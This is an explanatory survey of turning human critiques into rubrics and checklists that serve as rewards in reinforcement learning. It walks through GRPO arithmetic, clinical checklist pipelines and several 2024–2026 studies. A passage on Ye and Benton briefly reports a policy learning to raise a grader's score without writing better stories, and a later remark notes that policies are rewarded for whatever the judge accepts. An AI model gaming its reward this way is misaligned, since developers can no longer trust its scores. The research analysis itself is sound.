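# Turning Human Critiques into Rubrics and Checklists for Reinforcement Learning

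## From a written critique to a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of a language model's training, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, because a program can compare a result with the known solution or run the tests. For medical advice, a short story or the design of an experiment, the score has to come from human judgement, which experts tend to give in words. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly turned such comments into lists of explicit criteria. A second language model checks every new answer against the list, and the result serves as the score.

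In the older and still common method, people mark the better of two answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that such models overfit surface features like length and formatting and need many comparisons.

### Critiques, ratings and preference labels

A critique is a free-form comment by a person on what is good or bad in an answer. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) uses comments that clinicians left on medical notes drafted by an AI scribe, and gives a few synthetic examples with ratings from one to five stars. In these examples, "Prefer past tense" comes with four stars, and "Does not capture all the key clinical details discussed during the visit" comes with two. A developer who had only the ratings would know which note was worse, but not that one needed a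 change of tense and the other left out key clinical details. A preference label between two answers contains even less information, at most one bit.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training a grader on written critiques works better than training it on scores alone. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write short stories, with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, acting as the expert. They fine-tuned one version of an inexpensive grader to imitate the expert's full written assessments and another to imitate only its numerical scores. The grader trained only on scores was much less robust, because the story-writing model soon learned to raise the grader's score without writing stories the expert rated higher. This is only one setting, and a model wrote the critiques, so they are probably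 longer and more consistent than what a busy clinician types into a feedback box.

Real critiques also cover only what the critic noticed and bothered to write down, so silence on a point does not necessarily mean approval.

### The chain, worked through once

The example that follows is constructed; no study ran it. The prompt asks for a plan to test whether a tutoring app improves reading in eight-year-olds. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes a plan, and an expert in education research reads it. She complains that the plan leaves out how pupils get into one group or the other, names no reading test, gives no number of pupils, and claims an effect that the design cannot show. Someone, or more often another language model, rewrites her complaints as criteria, each of them one checkable statement about an answer:

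| Complaint | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on how pupils get into groups | States how the study assigns pupils to groups | 5 |
| No reading test | Names a reading test and when pupils take it | 3 |
| No number of pupils | States and justifies the number of pupils | 2 |
| Effect the design cannot show | Claims a causal effect the design cannot show | −4 |

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, usually with weights. The term comes from education, where rubrics turned implicit judgements of quality into explicit, repeatable ones (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*). A checklist is a simpler variant with yes/no questions and usually no weights. The last row is a pitfall criterion, which names a fault and takes points off any answer that commits it. This rubric is called a per-prompt rubric because it belongs to a single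 prompt. A shared rubric serves a whole task, like the 25 questions that Zhou and colleagues apply to one section of every clinical note.

The table adds to what the expert wrote. She asked for the number of pupils and a test, but the criteria also require a justification for the number and the timing of the test. Her critique didn't include any weights either. She might agree with all of these additions, but whoever rewrote her critique chose them.

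Next comes the judge, a language model that receives the prompt, an answer and a criterion and returns a verdict, typically yes or no. A rule then combines the verdicts into one number. The basic rule divides the points an answer earns, after subtracting any pitfall points, by the total of the positive weights:

reward = (weights of the criteria met, pitfalls counted as negative) / (sum of the positive weights)

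Suppose the policy writes a new plan that meets all three positive criteria but still claims a causal effect its design cannot support. The plan's reward is (5 + 3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.6. A plan that meets none of the positive criteria and makes the same claim gets −0.4.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, works this way. According to *OPD Before RL* (2026), its scores can fall below zero for the same reason. The paper reproduces part of the rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and loses 5 if it leaves out when to seek professional help, for instance if tingling or weakness gets worse. Gunjal and colleagues use a different rule. They phrase pitfalls positively, as things the answer avoids, so the pitfall's weight is added to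 the denominator and the plan above would earn 10/14, about 0.71.

### How GRPO uses the reward

A reward of 0.6 has no meaning for training until something says whether 0.6 is good. Older algorithms trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the group's average reward is the standard of comparison. Each answer gets an advantage:

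advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative advantage. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep training stable. In practice, groups contain 8 to 64 answers, but four are enough to show the arithmetic for the reading-app prompt.

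| Plan | Positive criteria met | Pitfall | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all three | no | 1.0 | +1.03 |
| B | all three | yes | 0.6 | +0.06 |
| C | assignment, test | no | 0.8 | +0.54 |
| D | test only | yes | −0.1 | −1.63 |

Plan B contains the overclaim that annoyed the expert, but GRPO still reinforces the plan slightly because plan D lowered the average reward to 0.575. If D had scored as well as C, the mean would have been 0.8 and B's advantage about −1.41. The −4 in the rubric lowers B's standing relative to the other plans the policy sampled, so it does not by itself discourage the claim.

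If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the deviations from the group's average are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens with a pass/fail reward. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p and writes G answers, all of them pass or all of them fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and eight answers, that is 43%, nearly all of it from groups in which every answer fails. The policy is therefore most likely to get no signal on the prompts where it most needs to improve.

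Partial credit helps here, which is one of the stronger practical arguments for rubrics. In the reading-app rubric, the four verdicts can combine in 16 ways, which produce 13 different scores. Some plans still tie, such as one that only explains the assignment and one that covers the test and the number of pupils but not the assignment, which both earn 5 points. In Bansal and colleagues' training runs, rewards varied within 44% of groups when the reward was graded, combining a rubric with automatic measurement, against 6.5% when it was pass/fail. More than half the groups still had no variation, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a graded reward almost always separates the answers.

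### Before explicit criteria

Researchers trained models on written feedback before they turned it into criteria. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 to summarize 100 Reddit posts and wrote a comment on each summary. The model then wrote 20 refinements of each summary using the comment. An automatic similarity measure picked the refinement closest to the comment, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected refinements. Human evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 51% of the time (±5 points), compared with 35% for the instruction-tuned model.

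A larger study by the same group, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), had weaker results. Paid annotators commented on the single most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries, and the trained model beat human-written summaries only 31.3% of the time. This rate was lower than in the earlier study partly because the annotators had also written new reference summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit ones 72% of the time. But with 100 comments, the method also did worse than the instruction-tuned model it had beaten a year earlier with the same number. The researchers suspect the comments were the reason. In 2022 they had written their own, often spelling out what the better summary should include, while the annotators' comments varied much more.

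In the same study, a reward model trained on the annotators' preferences, and used only to pick the best of 64 summaries, beat every fine-tuned model. Combining it with the model trained on comments raised the win rate against human summaries to 50.8%, though in a separate evaluation. The two kinds of feedback seem to have carried partly different information.

In the refinement method, each comment improves only one summary, and the next summary needs a new comment. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer at every step, which can mean a great many answers. Ye and Benton used roughly 100,000 graded samples to reach the best performance when they trained directly against their stand-in expert's scores, and no panel of clinicians will grade that many. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, note that good human critiques are costly to collect and that only a small share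 of preference data comes with them. A criterion gets around this shortage because a judge can apply it to any number of answers that the expert never sees.

Two other developments pushed in the same direction. By 2023, models such as GPT-4 could grade well enough to make criterion-by-criterion checks feasible. Then, according to Chen and colleagues, the success of automatically verified rewards in mathematics and coding made the lack of an equivalent for open-ended tasks more obvious. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that developers can read a rubric, see which criterion a low-scoring answer failed, and change that criterion. They can't do this with a reward model that outputs a single number. The survey traces explicit criteria in alignment back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that guides a model's feedback with a fixed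 list of written principles, and to work in 2024 that used natural-language rules directly as rewards for safety. Developers set those standards in advance rather than deriving them from comments on particular answers.

### What the studies cover

Very little published work follows a human comment all the way to a trained model. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that earlier research on rubric rewards mostly takes the rubric as given and asks how to use it. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) is an example, in which experts curate the rubrics directly and the experiments test whether they work as a training signal. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, a language model writes each rubric from a reference answer, without any critique. Zhou and colleagues distil clinicians' feedback into a checklist and test it carefully as an evaluation tool,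 but train no policy with it. Li and colleagues start from 12,000 human critiques and train with the resulting criteria, but the model they train compares two answers and names the better one.

Bansal and colleagues come closest to the full chain from human critique to training reward. Subject-matter experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained each grade. The researchers encoded the explanations as four weighted criteria, checked the judge's scores against the experts' labels, and then trained with GRPO. The task is narrow, though, and the policy is small (1.7 billion parameters). The reward also combines the rubric score with an automatic measure of retrieval quality, so the improvement of up to 6% in retrieval over pass/fail rewards can't be attributed to the rubric alone. Ye and Benton also go from feedback to rubric to GRPO, but their feedback comes from a model rather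 than a human.

For this reason, evidence that rubrics work in general does not establish that rubrics distilled from critiques work. A gain from training on criteria written from reference answers supports the later steps, from rubric to reward to policy, but does not show whether a criterion written from an expert's complaint keeps its meaning. Reference answers and critiques also lead to different criteria. A good reference plan for the reading-app study would readily yield the criterion about assigning pupils to groups. It would contain no unsupported causal claim, so a model could write the pitfall criterion only by guessing that policies tend to make that mistake, whereas the expert had just seen one make it.

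## Distilling a collection of critiques into one checklist

A single critique of a study plan gives a developer a handful of criteria, but a product in daily use brings in thousands of comments, many of them repeats or matters of taste, and someone has to reduce them to a short, usable checklist. Zhou and colleagues did this with the clinicians' comments on the AI scribe's notes. At almost every step of their pipeline, a complaint can change meaning or be lost.

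### From 7,700 comments to 25 questions

The data came from about 22,000 visits for which a clinician had left a star rating and a comment of more than two words. The researchers removed comments that weren't about the note, such as those on recording problems, and sorted the rest by section of the note. They built the checklist for one section, the assessment and plan, where the doctor records the diagnosis and the intended tests and treatments. About 7,700 comments were about this section.

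They also set some rules in advance. Every question must have a yes or no answer for every visit, so "not applicable" is not an option. A judge must be able to answer from the transcript of the visit and that one section of the note. The list must be short enough for a person to work through.

The 7,700 comments were too many for GPT-4o to process at once, so the researchers split them at random into eight batches of roughly 900 to 1,000. GPT-4o wrote yes/no questions from each batch, phrased so that "yes" means a good note. The researchers told it to use praise as well as complaints, to make each question address several comments if possible, and to avoid questions that fit only a few kinds of visit. This produced 97 candidate questions.

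The next step merges duplicate questions. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have vectors close together. Two questions are linked if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, is at least 0.85. Questions linked directly or through a chain of others form a cluster, and GPT-4o rewrites each cluster as a single question. The researchers chose 0.85 by looking at the clusters. In their example, a question about clearly separating medical issues and one about an easy-to-read layout that keeps problems apart became a question about good organization and clear separation, which no longer mentions ease of reading. They acknowledge that they have not rigorously evaluated this step and may be losing nuance.

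Another model then dropped questions that do not apply to every visit or that require other sections of the note to answer. For example, it dropped a question on whether the plan covers all the chronic conditions discussed, presumably because many patients have none. Merging and filtering left 50 questions.

The researchers then tested whether a judge can apply each question. For every question, they picked ten notes at random from those that pass it, and GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each note so that it should fail. If the question is about correct pronouns, for instance, the rewritten note might call a woman "he". The question's enforceability is the share of the ten rewritten notes for which the judge answers "no". The researchers removed ten of the 50 questions for scoring below 0.7, including one on avoiding unnecessary and speculative language. Clinicians had presumably raised that point themselves,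 but the judge missed too many violations of it.

Enforceability is a useful idea, but these scores are probably optimistic, because the faults a model introduces deliberately are likely to be cruder than those a scribe produces by accident. The measure also leaves out cases where the judge wrongly answers "no" to a good note. Nobody checked that the rewritten notes really break their criterion, so a low score may also mean that the rewriting model failed to break it.

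The last step chooses a subset of the 40 surviving questions. A model reads each comment next to the numbered questions and marks which questions address it. Coverage, C, is the share of comments that at least one question addresses. Diversity, D, measures how little the questions overlap. For two questions, the researchers divide the number of comments that both address by the number that at least one addresses (the Jaccard similarity), and D is one minus the average over all pairs. A list of k questions then scores

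score(k) = α · C + (1 − α) · D − λ · k

with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.0005. A beam search, which adds one question at a time and keeps several of the best partial lists as it goes, found the optimum at 25 questions.

With these settings, an extra question is worth adding if it raises coverage by a tenth of a percentage point, or about eight of the 7,700 comments. It can also be worth adding if it raises diversity, which a question that matches very few comments does easily because it hardly overlaps with the others. The formula ignores how serious a complaint is, so eight comments about a wrong dose count as much as eight about untidy paragraphs.

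Some of the 25 questions would be hard to write without having seen these notes go wrong. One checks that the note does not attribute the patient's statements to the physician, or the reverse. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write a checklist without showing it any feedback. Its ten questions cover requirements a textbook might list, such as a clear diagnosis, a follow-up timeline, and the risks and benefits of treatment.

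The refinement left some flaws, though. Two questions refer to the history of the present illness, a different section of the note, although the filter was meant to remove such questions. Two others both cover medication names and doses. Every question counts equally, so a note with a wrong dose would probably lose two points out of 25, even though nobody decided that doses should count double.

### Testing it against a generic checklist

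| Test | Generic checklist (10 questions) | Checklist from comments (25 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Diversity | 0.897 | 0.917 |
| Average enforceability | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy in telling one-star from five-star ratings | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Score drop on damaged notes | 0.91 | 2.30 |
| Experts' preferred note scores significantly higher (109 pairs) | no | yes |

The checklist from comments scores better in every comparison except average enforceability, but most of the margins mean less than they seem to, partly because it is two and a half times as long and adding questions cannot lower coverage. The generic checklist has ten questions, written by a model that had read no feedback, yet it is counted as addressing nearly 98% of that feedback (0.978). Reading 7,700 comments added only one percentage point. The measure must therefore count very loose matches, such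 as a complaint about a missing dose and a question about detailed treatment plans. High coverage does not show that the checklist kept the critics' specific points.

The rating test is odder because its input is the comment, not the note. Each comment becomes a row of ones and zeros recording which checklist questions it addresses, and a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, predicts from that row whether the clinician gave one star or five. The 0.70 therefore shows that a comment's topics help somewhat in guessing whether its writer was pleased, but not that a judge grading notes with the checklist could predict ratings. The 0.62 is no better than always guessing one star, since 1,113 of the 1,793 comments came with one star.

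To test the checklists on damaged notes, the researchers took 207 reference notes from a public dataset and deleted, repeated or shuffled sentences, or inserted irrelevant ones. They also used 67 notes with errors planted in the assessment and plan. Scores fell by an average of 2.30 points on the checklist made from comments and 0.91 on the generic one. The paper defines a checklist score as the proportion of questions passed, which can't fall by more than 1, so these figures must be on another scale, most likely the number of questions passed. If so, both checklists lost about 9% of their questions, since the one made from comments has 25 and the generic one has 10.

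One difference remains after this correction. Repeating sentences or shuffling them within a section did not significantly change the generic checklist's score, but the checklist built from comments detected both problems. Clinicians complain about redundancy and poor order, and the model that wrote the generic checklist from general knowledge did not include checks for them.

The 109 pairs are probably the best evidence, because people compared actual notes. For each pair, clinical experts at the company had chosen the better of two versions of the section, with at least two raters agreeing. The preferred versions scored higher on average with the checklist built from comments (p ≤ 0.05), while the generic checklist showed no significant difference. But a reward must rank most pairs correctly, and an average difference doesn't show that. A fairer test would also have compared the comment-based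 checklist with 25 questions written without feedback.

Zhou and colleagues present the checklist as a way to flag poor notes, and they still plan to have physicians test it for that use. They did not train a model with it. This matters most for enforceability, because a policy in training is rewarded for whatever the judge accepts and may produce notes that no rewriting model would.

There is little evidence from other fields so far. In *AutoChecklist*, Zhou and Tan (2026) implemented this pipeline and several rival methods as a software library. They tested four ways of generating checklists on 100 pairs of reviews and authors' rebuttals from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and correlated the share of checklist questions each rebuttal passed with the reviewer's rating. The method that builds a checklist from feedback had the weakest correlation, 0.192, which was not statistically significant.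 The strongest, 0.267, came from starting with dimensions of quality defined in advance. The feedback method ranked second of the four at predicting whether the reviewer would change the rating. With only 100 pairs and correlations this low, I wouldn't read much into the ranking.

### Learning criteria by predicting comments

Coverage asks only whether a question and a comment are about roughly the same thing. A harder test is whether someone who has the rubric, and has never met the expert, could write the expert's comment. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, build their method around this test. They work with inline comments, which a reviewer attaches to a particular passage of a document, and they treat the first rubric as a guess to be improved:

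1. A model reads the training comments and writes an initial rubric.
2. For each passage on which the expert commented, a model receives the document, the passage and the rubric. It writes the comment it expects from the expert and lists the criteria it used.
3. A judge compares this prediction with the real comment. It gives a score from 0 to 10 for whether both raise the same concern at the same level of detail, and explains the score.
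4. Another model revises the rubric. It can add a criterion for a concern the rubric missed, split one that is too broad, clarify when one applies, or merge duplicates.

The researchers run steps 2 to 4 ten times and keep the rubric that scores best on separate validation documents. The model that revises the rubric receives every prediction together with the criteria behind it, so it can identify which criterion failed on which comment.

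Each criterion consists of the conditions under which it applies, the concern itself, its boundary with neighbouring criteria, and examples of real passages and comments. The conditions allow a criterion that fits only some cases to stay in the shared rubric, whereas Zhou and colleagues had to delete questions that do not fit every visit.

The change from the first rubric to the last is easiest to see in the reviews of bachelor's students' research proposals. The first rubric had five criteria: missing citations, unscientific tone, research questions that are too broad, theories named without explanation, and vague methods. The final one had nine. Three of the new criteria covered the organization of sections, unclear wording, and literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and the ninth listed things the reviewer had praised. Old criteria also became more exact. In one comment,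 the reviewer asked why a student planned on 50 participants per group and called it unrealistic to find that many professionals for a bachelor's thesis. In the first rubric, this comment fell under missing detail. The final rubric also mentions feasibility, which is closer to what the reviewer meant.

Eight of the nine criteria describe faults because they were learned from critics. This makes the list awkward to use as a reward, since an almost empty proposal would have few of those faults.

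Yoshida and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks. Two use human comments, one on research proposals and the other on student essays. For the other seven, a model wrote the documents and then commented on them using an existing expert rubric. The table gives the average score for predicted comments on documents not used to build the rubric. The column for the seven constructed tasks is a mean calculated from the published scores.

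| What the predicting model receives | Research proposals | Essays | Seven constructed tasks | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 3.00 | 7.98 | 2.16 | 2.90 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.05 | 8.39 | 3.48 | 3.97 |
| Initial rubric | 3.21 | 8.54 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
| Refined rubric | 3.42 | 8.71 | 4.60 | 4.93 |

The rubric helps on average, and more than showing the model similar past comments does. But the gain is 2.4 points where a model wrote the comments from a rubric, and only 0.4 and 0.7 points where people wrote them. No one knows whether a human reviewer's habits can be reduced to a list as neatly as comments that were written from one. Refining the rubric adds only 0.27 points on average, compared with 1.76 for the first draft.

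The result on research proposals is closest to real use, but there is little evidence for it. One reviewer wrote all the comments on the 12 proposals, and three of those proposals were used for the final test. The standard deviation of scores across the five runs was 0.3 to 0.6 points, as large as the improvement.

One published prediction with a middling score of 5 captured the reviewer's broad concern but missed the specific request. The reviewer wanted terms such as "cultural sensitivities" defined so that the student could measure them, while the model asked in general terms for narrower questions. Predicting comments is also easier than reviewing, because the model already knows which passage drew a comment. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the comments and judged them. To check for favouritism, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 write the comments on three tasks. A rubric helped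 these models too, but by about 1.5 points on average, compared with 2.5 for Gemini on the same tasks.

The second test compared the learned rubrics with the expert rubrics behind six of the constructed tasks. A judge scored each learned rubric out of 10 for recall (how much of the expert rubric it covers) and precision (how well it avoids criteria that don't belong). Refinement raised recall from 8.07 to 9.24 and lowered precision slightly, from 7.99 to 7.80. More than half of the total gain in recall came from the health task, where it rose from 3.00 to 6.80; in biology and education, the first draft's recall was already close to 10. These scores are high, but the model that wrote the comments had access to the expert rubric, so they show that the method can recover a rubric from comments based on it. Recovering criteria from human reviewers is harder when they leave out many of their objections.

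In the third test, a model revised deliberately poor documents three times, and the researchers counted how many more items of the expert rubric each document satisfied at the end. The gain was 3.41 items without a rubric, 4.03 with the initial rubric, and 4.30 with the refined one. In education, the rubrics didn't help (0.84 without, 0.78 with the refined rubric). This test is closer to training than anything in the clinical study, because a model acts on the criteria and the result improves by an independent standard. But the rubric was only part of the prompt, and the model's weights didn't change.

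### Feedback that nobody asked for

Clinicians and reviewers write critiques because someone asks for them. Chatbot users also give critiques in passing, when they write "revise it" or repeat a request that the model misunderstood. These remarks are far more common than expert reviews, but researchers disagree about how useful they are.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use feedback from user conversations at scale. It used GPT-4 to search 148,715 conversations between users and ChatGPT for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, with nine categories of each. About 13% of the conversations contained such a sign, with 13,582 showing dissatisfaction and 5,447 showing satisfaction. GPT-4 agreed moderately well with human annotators on dissatisfaction (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and better on satisfaction (0.69).

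GPT-4 then summarized what each user seemed to want, such as concise and direct answers. For training, GPT-4 used the summary to write a better answer, which the researchers paired with the answer the user had disliked. They used the resulting 20,281 pairs to train small models with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For evaluation, a judge used the summary as a checklist for that one conversation when comparing two answers.

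Without the checklist, GPT-4 often preferred an ordinary answer to the one written for the user's stated wishes. With it, GPT-4 chose the tailored answer from its own version of the data more than 70% of the time. A judge that has just read the user's wishes would be expected to do this, so the result is weak evidence that the summaries were right. On whole comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time.

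Training on the pairs improved the small models, but it is less clear that the users' feedback caused the improvement. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user queries, the win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 15.4% to 32.4%. The same model reached 30.5% after training on pairs that GPT-4 had written and ranked without any user feedback, so the feedback itself added about two points.

Work after *Wildfeedback* was more sceptical of user feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that when a strong model uses a user's feedback to rewrite a weak model's answer, the result is not necessarily better than what the strong model writes from scratch. Training on such feedback improved scores on MT-Bench but not on a harder benchmark.

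*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that researchers measured the benefit of user feedback poorly. The authors took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant one error in each, in four different ways, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deletes every account. The model also wrote the short complaint a user might send. A second model then repaired the answer, with or without seeing the complaint.

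Both models fixed more errors when they were given the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, fixed 86.3% without it and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a small one, went from 49.2% to 80.8% according to the paper's tables, though the paper's text gives slightly lower figures. The small model gained more from detailed complaints, improving by 32 points when the user explained the fix, 17 when the user only named the problem, and 10 when the user only said the answer was wrong. On 1,000 real complaints from chat logs, including the complaint raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

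They then asked a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two repairs in cases where only the repair made with feedback had fixed the problem. For the large model, it chose the correct repair 54.6% of the time on the planted errors and 34% of the time on the real complaints. The judge could usually detect the planted errors, since it preferred the undamaged original to the damaged copy in over 96% of cases when nothing else differed between them. Once both answers had been revised, better style seems to have outweighed the remaining mistake.

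Don-Yehiya and colleagues do not test explicit criteria, but their results are a good argument for them. The judge agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) when it was given the user's correction and only had to decide whether the answer followed it, but it often chose the wrong answer when it had to find the better one unaided. A criterion written from the user's complaint gives the judge the easier task of checking for something specific.

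However, the paper's title claims more than its evidence shows. The large model repaired most of the planted errors without any help, so it could already work out much of what the users knew. On the real complaints, agreement with human annotators was only 0.24, so those fix rates are rough. They also favor the model that received feedback, because a repair counts as successful if the answer does what the complaint asked, and only that model had read the complaint. The researchers did not train a model, though they expect the result to carry over to training.

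### Complaints that fit one case

Before using the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide which ones should apply to every future user who asks the same question. The model kept 47.9% of them. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%. The rejected complaints include personal wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only afterward mentions that it should be vegan.

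The remaining half is still too specific for a shared checklist. For example, a complaint about a missing condition in a database command applies only to requests for that command. It could become a criterion in a rubric for that one prompt, but a checklist for a whole task can keep only the general concern behind it.

The clinical pipeline makes this trade throughout. Suppose a clinician comments that the plan does not tell the patient to stop her blood thinner before surgery. GPT-4o is instructed to avoid questions that apply to few visits, and the filter would remove any it wrote anyway. The closest of the 25 questions is whether the section accurately captures all relevant diagnostic and management details. The coverage measure would probably count the comment as addressed, but the judge would have to find the missing instruction in the transcript without the clinician's knowledge of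 what to look for. The judge is most likely to answer "yes" wrongly in the cases where the comment was most useful.

Shi and colleagues gave up the same kind of information when they built their test set. They sorted the conversations into 70 groups and kept the ten from each whose preferences were most typical of the group, so that the test would reflect majority preferences. That is reasonable for a general chatbot, but in medicine a mistake may do the most harm in an unusual case.

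*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the opposite approach to the same kind of document. It uses rubrics written for each case, arguing that a correct note depends on the patient and the situation. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, two per case. Such a rubric can include the blood thinner, but someone has to write a new one for the next patient.

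## Criteria written for each prompt, by experts and by models

Training a policy can take many thousands of prompts, far more than the 823 cases for which the clinicians wrote rubrics. Developers can pay experts to write criteria on that scale, or have a language model write them from sources such as a reference answer, a batch of failed answers or web search results. Researchers have tried both, and the policies they trained usually improved. But some studies compare the trained policy only with the same model before training, which makes it hard to tell whether the criteria caused the improvement.

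### Experts as authors

The most laborious process is in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, from Surge AI, a company that sells expert-made training data. Domain experts wrote 1,000 prompts that resemble office work, most often business writing (39%) and scheduling (22%), with many requirements in each. For each prompt, an expert wrote a reference response and consulted it while writing the rubric. A second expert reviewed the rubric, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The rubrics have 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19.

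Before writing criteria, the experts read several model answers to the prompt and restated what the user wanted and why. In the paper's example, a user wants to improve their Spanish, but the same message contains a fluent summary of a Spanish article on economics. A rubric that followed the request literally would reward lists of beginner vocabulary, and a policy trained on it would learn to ignore how much Spanish the user already knows.

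The experts also split criteria only down to the smallest unit that is still meaningful, although the usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing. If a travel plan earns separate points for naming a train, a platform and a departure time, a plan with the wrong train still earns all three points.

The judge then had to apply each criterion correctly. The expert graded the reference response by hand and checked that the judge agreed, then edited the response so that the correct verdict changed and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart". The expert fixed this by specifying the repetition of stressed initial consonants. In Zhou and colleagues' enforceability test, a model makes the edits instead of an expert.

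The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 900 of the prompts. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and the reward was the share of criteria each answer met. A pass/fail reward would have been almost useless because Qwen3-4B initially met about 58% of the criteria, so it would almost never have met all of them. Even a model that met each of 19 criteria 95% of the time would pass the whole rubric only 38% of the time if the criteria were independent.

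| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same set (share of criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF (tasks passed) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge (tasks passed) | 41.1% | 51.2% |

AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge are instruction-following benchmarks written by other teams, so the gains of 8.4 and 10.1 points are better evidence than the gain on the researchers' own prompts. The training prompts had only one turn, yet the largest rise was in following instructions from earlier in a conversation, from 23.6% to 45.7%. The researchers also note that the trained model nearly matches an untrained Qwen3 model about sixty times its size (73.9%), but this result comes from roughly 100 held-out prompts by the same writers as the training prompts and probably does not hold much more widely.

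These figures all come from a single training run and compare the policy with itself before training. No run used the same prompts with model-written rubrics or with a plain score from the judge, so the results show that expert rubrics work as a reward, but not that experts were needed to write them. The researchers point out that the AdvancedIF team gained only 6.7 points on its own benchmark with model-written rubrics, but acknowledge that the two projects used different models and training methods.

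A second experiment in the paper has the same limitation. It trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model with 355 billion parameters, to carry out tasks in a simulated company, using rubrics written by experts. After one pass through the data, the model solved 36.8% of held-out tasks, up from 25.4%, and improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks of tool use.

### Experts who set the standards once

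Writing a rubric for every prompt is expensive, so in *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) experts wrote a fixed list of professional standards, and models wrote the rubric for each prompt. Doctoral students wrote 103 standards for mathematics, and practising physicians wrote 50 for medicine, such as accurate medication and dosage, recognition of emergencies, and suitable tone.

For each prompt, a model picks the most relevant standards, weights them from 0 to 10, and turns each into a concrete criterion. Further model calls merge, audit and rewrite the criteria. On a sample of 5,000 mathematics questions, the audit left only 7% of the rubrics unchanged and cut the average number of criteria from 4.82 to 4.09. The most common problem was overlap.

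Experts then inspect samples of the results. An expert who disagrees with the judge first works out whether the fault lies in the policy's answer, the judge's verdict, the criterion or the standard behind it. Experts can change a standard only between training runs.

Every criterion keeps the ID of the standard it came from. Suppose the policy overlooks a drug that a patient must not take, and on another prompt leaves out a safety limit. With rubrics written separately for each prompt, these look like two unrelated failures. With the IDs, both count against the same standard, and the training system uses the count to decide when the policy needs extra teaching:

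1. At each training step, the system calculates how often the policy failed each standard.
2. Among the standards it failed at least 75% of the time, the eight worst each add one to a running counter.
3. When a counter reaches eight, reinforcement learning pauses, and the policy trains directly on good answers that a stronger model wrote for that standard.
4. Reinforcement learning resumes.

Wang and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen3-8B. The HealthBench figures come from 500 of its prompts. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a broader set of mathematics problems.

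| Reward in training | HealthBench | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.4 | 23.3 | 84.3 |
| Final answer right or wrong | – | 37.8 | 89.2 |
| Five generic criteria for every prompt | 47.8 | 39.3 | 87.6 |
| Per-prompt rubrics without the experts' standards | 47.3 | 33.0 | 89.7 |
| Per-prompt rubrics from the standards, before the audit | 48.2 | 36.7 | 86.9 |
| The same rubrics after the audit | 50.5 | 41.6 | 90.9 |
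| The same, with extra teaching | 53.5 | 44.6 | 91.3 |

Per-prompt rubrics written without the experts' standards did worse than five generic criteria on HealthBench and much worse on AIME. In mathematics, rubrics that had not gone through the audit did worse than checking the final answer.

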